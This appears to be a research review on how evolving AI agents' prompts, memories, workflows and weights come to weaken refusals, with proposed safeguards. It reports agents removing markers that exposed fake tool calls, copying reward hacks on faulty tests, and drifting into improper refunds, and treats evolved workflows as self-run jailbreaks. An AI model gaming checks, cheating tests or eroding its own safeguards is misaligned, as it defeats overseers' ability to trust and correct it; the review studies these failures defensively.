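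The retry formula accounts for much of the drop. Suppose each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time, the answers are independent, and the picking step returns a refusal only when all three answers are refusals. The system then refuses with probability 0.363³, or 4.8%, which is close to the measured 5.6%. The evolved workflow is in effect a three-try Best-of-N attack that the agent runs on its own model. The match is probably a little closer than retries alone would produce, because Shao and colleagues ran the model with very little randomness. Its three answers to a request should often have agreed, which would have left more refusals. The evolved workflow's instructions may also have made the model less likely to refuse.

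The selection here was incidental, but the experiment compares only the first workflow with the winner. The losing workflows might have refused just as rarely, in which case the cause would be rewriting the workflows, not choosing the best scorer. The result also comes from one search, on a model that already complied with more than half the requests.

Adding an instruction to the picking step to pay attention to safety raised refusals only to 13.1%. The step could have done much better. If the model still refused 36% of the time, as it did before the search, and its three answers were independent, at least one would be a refusal 74% of the time. Always picking a refusal when there was one would then have made the system safer than it was before the search. Even if the three answers always agreed, the system would have refused 36% of the time.

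### Agents that rewrite their own programs

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program in a repeated cycle, which *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) summarizes. The agent attempts a set of coding problems and receives a score. A diagnosis step then uses the record of the run to propose a change to the agent's program, and the agent makes the change. Versions with high scores are more likely to become parents of new versions, but those with low scores keep a small chance. The resulting programs form a family tree.

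In one experiment, the aim was to stop the agent from pretending to use tools, for instance by writing that it had run a test when it hadn't. Real tool calls left markers in the log, so a marker in the agent's own prose showed that it had imitated a tool call without making one. One descendant scored highly by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The check could then no longer detect fake tool calls, though the agent still made them.

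Although nobody intended it, this was aimed selection under the definitions used so far, because the score rose when the check failed. It resembles the decoys that exploit a judge's mistakes in a jailbreak search, except that here the evolving program could alter the tools the judge relied on. Such gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions. Another descendant, whose lineage had started by improving the logging, reduced the faked tool use to some extent without gaming the check. The removed markers are a single case, so they show that a lineage can lose a safeguard this way, but not how often this happens.

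Agents can also pass on tools from one task to the next. Shao and colleagues gave 25 pairs of similar tasks to agents built on eight models. An agent could write a tool during the first task and reuse it in the second, where a security flaw would matter more. On average, the second task went wrong 65.5% of the time, in about half of these cases because the tool itself contained the flaw. The study had no comparison group of agents that wrote a new tool for each task, so it is unclear whether reuse makes flaws more common or only preserves them.

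### What an evolved system prompt comes to contain

The most direct test of decay would be to put a safety rule into a system prompt, evolve the prompt for performance, and record when the rule disappears. No published study seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from experiments that evolved system prompts that contained no safety rule.

In *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026), a language model called the prompt agent rewrites other agents' system prompts and its own. It reads 16 worked examples, about half of them failures, and proposes a new version of the prompt. The new version joins an archive if it scores at least as well as its parent on the same examples. Prompts with high scores are more likely to be chosen as parents, but each child lowers a prompt's chance of being chosen again. A prompt with three children has 57% of the selection weight it would have with none. Each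 run lasts five generations, with two offspring per generation.

Average accuracy on five kinds of problem rose from 71.9% with hand-written prompts to 76.4% with evolved ones. The wording changed a great deal. The original prompt for olympiad mathematics told the model to think step by step and told it where to put the answer. The evolved one has five numbered rules, which tell the model not to guess from what contest answers usually look like, not to assume that quantities are whole numbers, and to recheck the endpoints when counting. The evolved prompt for programming warns against reusing the names of built-in functions. Each rule addresses a mistake that had lowered the scores of earlier versions.

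Tao and colleagues attribute the changes in the prompt agent's instructions to selection, since the archive excludes any version that scores below its parent. Evolved prompts therefore come to state what the score rewards. They did not mention safety, which the score did not measure.

The admission rule accepts ties, which suggests that a rewrite that dropped a safety rule would enter the archive if none of the 16 examples called for that rule. The safety rule would then survive only if later rewrites copied it faithfully. Some of the evolved instructions would help by accident, because they tell the prompt agent to make targeted additions instead of sweeping changes and never to ask for brevity, which removes one reason to cut old text.

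Five generations would be too few to show whether the rule lasts. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of dropping the rule, the rule would still have a 95% chance of surviving all five. A useful experiment would need many more generations, and a second run in which agents without the rule would score lower on some test questions.

The evolved prompts also push the agent to finish its tasks. The prompt for visual puzzles forbids the agent from citing time or complexity as a reason for stopping early. That is sensible for puzzles, but studies of agents with memory suggest that text encouraging an agent to continue can weaken its refusals.

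### Memory that accumulates

Some agents take notes on past tasks and read them before new ones. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on real software bugs for three rounds and distill strategies from its attempts. The agent used Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, and its weights stayed fixed. Adding the strategies to the model's prompt lowered its refusal rate on requests for malicious code from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it wrote harmful code rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because the other 25% of replies contained neither a refusal nor harmful code.

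This decline is much larger than the one in the workflow experiment, but selection among rivals didn't cause it. There was only one agent, and each round added to what it already had, so versions with safer notes never competed with riskier ones to leave more copies. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and the whole change falls under transmission. A weaker kind of selection may operate inside the memory, because the agent decides which lessons to write down and which to look up, but the experiment didn't vary either choice.

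In both experiments, the researchers tried to restore refusals by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. In the memory experiment, they told the agent that the notes were for reference only and that it must make its own decision.

| What changed | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | With added instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |

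The instructions recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals in each case. A more specific instruction did better on a related problem, though one that had not arisen through evolution. Agents often turned downloaded software into tools without noticing malicious code hidden inside. When Shao and colleagues told them to assess the software's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe, refusals rose from 7% to 69% for one model and from 3% to 69% for another.

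Memory can also change behavior suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent served users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it began giving refunds it shouldn't have. Shortly before, it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had apparently concluded that refunds earn good ratings. One run with ten test queries can't show how common such jumps are. But smooth curves like those in the theory section wouldn't predict a jump like this one, because a single remembered event caused it.

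### Harmless experience

Bug fixes have nothing to do with malware, so it is unclear why notes about them should affect refusals. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with seven models, again with fixed weights. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, such as using a shopping site or doing chores in a simulated house, and then faced separate sets of harmful tasks.

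With one kind of memory, a fixed collection of procedures extracted in advance, agents carried out a larger share of harmful tasks for every model on all three benchmarks. On harmful browser tasks, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The browser benchmark has only 100 tasks, so chance could explain Claude's six-point increase, but it is very unlikely to explain increases in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

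Any long addition to a prompt might distract a model from its safety training, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with an equal length of extra standing instructions. They ran this test with another kind of memory, which keeps growing as the agent works. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks the agent carried out.

| Model | No notes | With notes | Same length, no notes |
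|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the notes was responsible. This is the best-controlled result among the memory studies, though the longer instructions kept their original safety requirements and may have reinforced them slightly.

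Three annotators then read cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In many cases, the notes described a step that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting something. In many others, they gave only a general routine, such as opening a container and putting an object inside. The notes recorded how to complete tasks, but none recorded when to stop. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents even less safe.

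Some of the decline, however, came from greater competence rather than a loss of restraint. In up to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes mainly fixed formatting errors in the agent's output that had previously made it fail at the harmful task. The share was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much lower for most models on the browser tasks. A benchmark that counts completed tasks can't distinguish this improvement from a weaker safeguard.

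In agents with a growing memory, safety declined early and then mostly leveled off. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, one Qwen model's rate of unsafe behavior rose only from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues stress that safety never recovered, but the small size of the change also matters. In most of the experiments, the agent read only three notes at a time, so a thousand stored notes could affect a given decision little more than a few dozen could. This limit does not apply to safety losses that build up in a prompt or program.

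Memory can preserve refusals too. In another experiment, the researchers also gave the agents 50 harmful tasks and controlled which responses went into memory. When they stored only completed harmful tasks, GPT-4o's behavior kept getting worse. Storing refusals largely stopped the decline, even when the memory also held completed harmful tasks. But the agent then succeeded less often at harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too many of them. Both compliance and refusal carried over into later behavior and spread beyond the situations they came from.

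### Weights trained on the model's own successes

Some self-improving systems also update the model's weights, so they can lose the refusals learned in training. For example, a model may generate problems, attempt them, and train on the attempts that a program marks correct. Selection among the answers then shapes the next version of the weights, but there is still only one model at a time.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) applied two such methods to three small models for 500 steps. The training rewarded reasoning and problem-solving. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model refused before and after one of the methods.

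| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2 | 72.1 |

The average loss is about 25 percentage points, and the other method gave similar results. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps. When the researchers continued one Gemma run to 5,000 steps, the refusal rate fell 23 points in the first 500 steps and another 14 in the remaining 4,500, ending at 61.2%. Shao and colleagues also found a gradual decline when they tracked self-training over 200 steps, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterward raised one model's rate of safe replies only from 59.5% to 62.8%.

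The remedy that Liu, Fu and Ho propose acts during the training. They first break the model's internal activity down into a large number of features and find those that contribute most to refusals, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total. Switching these features off in the Llama model cut refusals from 96% to 49%, while changing an equal number of random features had no consistent effect. The self-training then maximizes

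task reward − λ × (shift in the safety features)

where the shift measures how far the features' activity has moved from its original pattern, and λ sets how heavily that counts. All other features can change freely. This works somewhat like purifying selection in biology, which removes harmful mutations in essential genes.

With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95% in all three models, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as without it. In the 5,000-step run, the refusal rate ended at 95.8%, and task performance was within half a point of the unprotected model's. Directly rewarding replies that a separate model judged safe preserved fewer refusals and slowed task improvement.

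The benefit may be smaller than it appears. The protected models could refuse up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and its test of different values suggests that 0.1 would be too weak. Its proof that refusals can't change much while the shift stays small relies on a bound with an unknown constant, so it doesn't guarantee any particular refusal rate. The test used a fixed list of plain requests rather than a new search against the protected models, like the one Samvelyan and colleagues ran against their retrained Llama 2.

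### Selection by an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies models whose weights change in response to what an audience likes. Two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers said which they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice and discarded the other version. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

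This process selects among variants and passes on their traits through the weights, but for only one round. The trained models won more readers. In a check with real people, 56% preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's. The table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged for harmful content before and after training with readers' comments.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
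|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of harm in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The paper's headline figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Several of the other increases are also only a few texts. Still, nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell by more than a quarter even as readers came to like the posts better, so appealing more to an audience doesn't always increase disinformation.

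The instruction to stay truthful was in the models' prompt the whole time, but the models followed it less reliably after training. Checking that the prompt still contained the instruction would not have revealed the problem.

El and Zou compare each trained model with the untrained one. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen versions would also have helped, because training on its own writing might make a model less careful regardless of what readers prefer. The self-training experiments and most of the jailbreak searches leave the same question open.

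### Cheating that agents copy from each other

Agents can also pick up behavior from others working alongside them, much as bacteria acquire genes from neighbors as well as from parents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could pass by writing code to satisfy that particular test, but their instructions forbade this and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

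Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule, and what the agents inherited was an example from the shared record.

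Agents started cheating without needing an example to copy. Vaid traced many of the first cheats to a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and no teammates' code, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Evolved prompts come to include statements of what the score rewards, and in this case one such statement was enough to weaken a rule that was still in place.

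Rejecting a cheat slowed its spread but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Unlike GPTFuzzer, which discards its failures, the shared record kept rejected code where other agents could copy it, so rejection didn't select against it. Honest warnings in the team chat worked better than rejection when the record carried no labels, with only 20% of agents cheating after a warning. When the record had labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

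Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from a single agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors. The planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

Susceptibility varied a lot between models. Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in all the OpenAI models tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in safety training may partly explain the variation.

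For a lineage, it matters most whether agents keep cheating once the example is gone. Cheating partly persisted within one conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the rate was 39% if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Cheating spread easily among agents that could see each other's code, but very little passed to successors through notes.

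## Whether the jailbreak results carry over to evolving agents

A jailbreak search keeps a prompt because the target model didn't refuse. A developer who evolves an agent keeps a version because it fixed more bugs or finished more web tasks. Predicting from jailbreak searches that refusals will decline in agent lineages takes an argument with three premises:

1. The safeguard, or the text that acts on it, differs between agents, and successors inherit the differences.
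2. Agents that refuse less score higher.
3. Nothing removes those agents from the lineage.

If all three premises hold for long enough, refusals decline. Jailbreak searches are designed to satisfy them, so the results show what can happen when the premises hold, but not whether they hold for a particular lineage.

### Variation and inheritance

The first premise has good support. Language models rewrite agents' prompts, workflows and notes freely, and in some experiments such changes lowered refusal rates by tens of percentage points. Successors can inherit the changes exactly, because software copies files without errors. Behavior that an agent picks up from its neighbors is less heritable. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread quickly between agents that could see each other's code, but successors picked up very little of it from a predecessor's notes.

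### Whether refusing lowers the score

The second premise is much weaker because most programming problems and web tasks never require a refusal. Suppose an agent without a safeguard solves 600 tasks on a benchmark, and an otherwise identical agent with the safeguard solves slightly fewer because it refuses some. The table, calculated with the formula from the theory section, shows how long roulette-wheel selection would take to cut the share of agents with the safeguard from 99% to 50%.

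| Tasks lost by refusing, out of 600 | Fitness cost (%) | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 2,755 |
| 6 | 1 | 457 |
| 12 | 2 | 227 |
| 60 | 10 | 44 |

Accidentally dropping the safeguard in 1% of rewrites would alone have the same effect in about 70 generations. An agent would have to lose nearly 40 of the 600 tasks by refusing before selection removed the safeguard faster than these accidents do. Small losses would also be hard to detect. If the benchmark has 1,000 tasks and each result is partly luck, chance can typically move a score by up to 15 tasks.

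Attackers get much clearer feedback than evolving agents do. GPTFuzzer used a judge to check after every query whether a template had worked, whereas an agent's score combines hundreds of results, nearly all of them unrelated to refusing.

Refusing can lower an agent's score even on a benchmark that contains nothing harmful, because models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Selection against those mistakes could also weaken refusals of harmful requests, depending on how closely the two kinds of refusal are linked. They seem partly separable, since rewording the refusals used for training in Kim and Kim's experiment made a model much more willing to answer harmless requests but hardly more willing to answer harmful ones.

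The second premise is most plausible when the score reflects how satisfied people are. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent's memory held past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the memory, no model chose such an action in any case. But the researchers designed the cases to expose this problem, so the results don't show how often real feedback favors harmful actions.

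### Losing a safeguard that costs nothing

A lineage can lose a safeguard even if refusing doesn't affect the score. Suppose a program repeatedly finds an improved agent and replaces all the others with copies of it. If 5% of the improving rewrites also drop the safety rule, the rule has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of surviving 20 improvements. Biologists call this hitchhiking, where a gene spreads because it happens to sit near a useful one. The loss is abrupt because every later agent descends from the one that lost the rule.

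In Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment, picking the most complete of three answers improved the workflow but also made refusals rarer. A developer can restore a rule lost by hitchhiking without giving up much, but reversing this change would also undo the improvement.

### Whether anything removes unsafe agents

The third premise depends on what developers do. Most of the experiments on evolving agents left safety out of the score because they were meant to show what happens without it. Large AI companies test their models for safety and retrain them when they find weaknesses. But those tests cover the model as shipped, and a customer who evolves an agent on top of it may measure only performance.

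The rate at which refusals decline also depends on where the safeguard is stored and what the lineage can change.

### A rule the lineage can edit

If the safeguard is a sentence in a prompt that the lineage rewrites, one deletion removes it. A system prompt apparently stopped AutoDAN's search against Llama 2, but a lineage that can edit its system prompt can delete the safeguard without searching for a jailbreak. Success rates from jailbreak studies are therefore weak evidence about this case. Whether the safeguard lasts depends on how often a rewrite drops it, how often a later one restores it, and how much it lowers performance, none of which jailbreak studies measure.

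A lineage can also keep the rule and add text that weakens it. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about how the system accepts code made cheating far more common, even though the rule was still in place. An auditor who checked only that the rule was present would have missed this change.

### A trained refusal in fixed weights

When the model's weights stay fixed, the evolved text has to get around the model's refusals, as a jailbreak does. The closest parallel is the version of GPTFuzzer that searched for one template to fit 100 different questions, since an agent's prompt also surrounds every request the agent receives. The template it found succeeded against Llama 2 three times as often as the best handwritten one. AutoDAN's prompts are a poorer guide because each evolved for a single request.

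The jailbreak results carry over to evolving agents only where refusing lowers the agent's score. There, selection works against the refusal much as an attacker would, and the results suggest that text able to defeat it probably exists and may not take many generations to find. Where refusing doesn't lower the score, selection doesn't favor such text, but rewriting could still produce it by chance. A drifting search, which copies prompts regardless of their scores, would help show how often that happens.

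A jailbreak search also succeeds if only one prompt in thousands gets through. A lineage of evolving agents passes on the prompts that did best at their tasks, which aren't necessarily the ones that weaken refusals most.

However, text that evolves for ordinary work may tend to weaken refusals even when it isn't selected to do so, as notes on harmless tasks did. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced a Qwen model's output. The notes stayed strongly influential through the model's deepest layers, while the influence of extra standing instructions of the same length faded. Evolved text about completing tasks might therefore outweigh a safety instruction in the same prompt. These estimates are indirect, though, and come from one family of models.

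Changing the underlying model may undo some of the damage. Prompts evolved on one model often fail on another, so text that happens to weaken one model's refusals may have less effect on its replacement. The lineage could then adapt to the new model.

### A model the lineage can retrain or replace

If the lineage can change the weights, the refusal itself can disappear, and we can learn little from evidence about prompts. Refusals weakened in three small models that were trained on their own successes. Shao and colleagues also tested an agent that learned to use a computer by training on tasks it generated from its own failures. After the training, it no longer refused harmful or biased instructions or avoided phishing sites.

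Replacing the model could be even faster, because an optimizer that chooses among models by benchmark score could switch in a single generation to one that never learned to refuse. The penalty that Liu, Fu and Ho used to preserve refusals during training wouldn't prevent this, because it holds particular features of the original model in place. It also requires training that adjusts the weights in small, calculated steps, so it can't protect a lineage that evolves only prompts.

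### Hendrycks's general argument

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, makes a much broader claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition between companies and between countries will subject AI agents to natural selection, and that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. He uses "selfishness" to mean behavior that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it.

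In one of his examples, an agent with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the weaker rule will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it.

Hendrycks also doubts that most of the ways cooperation evolves in nature would protect people. Animals help partners who can return the favor and relatives who share their genes, but advanced AI systems would have little to gain from humans and aren't related to them. He puts more hope in deliberate measures, such as incentives, built-in consciences and institutions that restrain selfish agents.

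The economics blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) criticizes Hendrycks's argument for being purely verbal and reaching such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many. Harris's model of self-designing AIs has since filled part of this gap, though its result about deception depends on what evaluators reward and what they can detect.

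### Breeding and blind selection

In the most developed reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to breeding animals. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but point out that dogs do too. People controlled which dogs reproduced, often killed the aggressive ones, and ended up with many obedient breeds. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the criteria.

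They argue that competition needn't make breeding dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer, partly because an airline with a bad safety record loses business. But they don't assume that domestication makes a species safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish and dangerous if those systems reproduced without human control and competed for resources. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats this concession for a general audience.

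The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. But they think breeding can fail too, because developers select AI systems for intelligence, whereas farmers bred animals for traits such as milk, which didn't make the animals harder to control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selecting stronger chess programs haven't made those programs harder to control.

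Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behavior, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is a risk but notes that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years.

Most of this dispute is about whether AI systems will become selfish, but a lineage of agents can stop refusing harmful requests without becoming selfish. Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine an example of domestication because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. Yet one of its agents removed the markers that would have exposed fake tool calls.

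Breeding reliably protects only the traits that breeders check. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A developer who scores agents only on their code runs a similar risk. The comparison with domestication is a good reply to Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, but it gives little reassurance about a safeguard that the score doesn't measure.

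### Keeping safeguards out of what agents inherit

A developer can keep the optimizer from deleting the safety rule by storing the rule where the optimizer can't edit it and adding it to the finished prompt each time the agent runs. Filtering, logging and permission checks can run in a separate program that the agent can't change.

Some proposals would put reproduction under outside control. *Robot Evolution* (2021) suggests letting evolving robots reproduce only in central facilities, where people could test each new robot, limit the number produced and stop the process entirely. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such control would be hard to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

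The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence for separation, because its agent defeated the check by altering tools the check relied on. But no study described so far compares lineages that can edit a safety rule with lineages that can't, so the recommendation is based mostly on reasoning.

An external rule can still fail if the text around it evolves to weaken it. An external filter can also become a target. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect control of evolving AI with antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Suppose an agent gains one point when a forbidden shortcut gets past the filter, and nothing when the filter blocks it or when the agent doesn't try. Trying never scores worse than holding back, so selection favors agents that try and succeed. If each blocked attempt instead costs *c* points, trying pays on average only when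 its chance of success is greater than

*c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of nine points, the shortcut has to work more than 90% of the time. But the penalty also applies when the filter blocks something harmless, so a large penalty could make agents too cautious.

### Scoring safety at every selection step

An optimizer that selects parents every generation should also test their safety every generation, because an unsafe agent may have many descendants by the time of a final check. The evidence that this would work is encouraging but indirect. Tao and colleagues evolved system prompts that came to state what the score rewarded, and Zhao and colleagues largely stopped the decline in their experiment by storing refusals in memory.

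If safety points were added to performance points, a gain in performance could make up for a loss in safety. If dropping a rule loses 10 safety points and gains 12 coding points, the less safe agent scores higher. A developer can avoid this by requiring every parent to reach a minimum safety score, but checking this reliably takes many tests. An agent that complies with 5% of harmful requests has a 36% chance of passing all of 20 tests and a 0.6% chance of passing all of 100. Rarer failures are much harder to catch, since an agent that fails on one request in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing all 100 tests.

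The judge's errors are another weakness, because an agent that exploits them can pass the trick on to its descendants. The tests also need to include harmless requests, or the lineage may start refusing too much, as agents with stored refusals did. Tests of an agent's replies can miss flaws in its tools. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool for security flaws when an agent creates it and having a language model check it again before reuse, but they didn't test this.

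### Retesting with new attacks

If a developer uses the same safety tests in every generation, the agents can adapt to them over time. The retrained Llama 2 resisted nearly all the old attack prompts but far fewer of the prompts from a new search. Developers therefore also need tests that they don't use for selection, and a jailbreak search is a good way to produce them.

Researchers could run the same search, with the same query limit, against an early agent and one of its descendants. If the search takes 500 queries to break the early agent and 50 to break the descendant, the safeguard has probably weakened, even if both agents refuse every plain request. The experiments on evolving agents mostly used fixed tests, so they could have missed this kind of weakening.

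A search that finds nothing may have been too short or used the wrong kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues' automated search missed many weaknesses that human contestants found. An agent may also behave well only when it recognizes a test. If the developer keeps only the agents that survive the new attacks, those attacks become part of selection, so the next check will need different ones.

Long searches against every version would be expensive, so developers have to decide which lineages need them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to decide when a system is evolvable enough to require such controls. They also recommend assessing the whole agent system, not just the model. The memory and workflow experiments support this recommendation. The models' weights never changed, so testing the model alone before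 and after would have found no decline in refusals.
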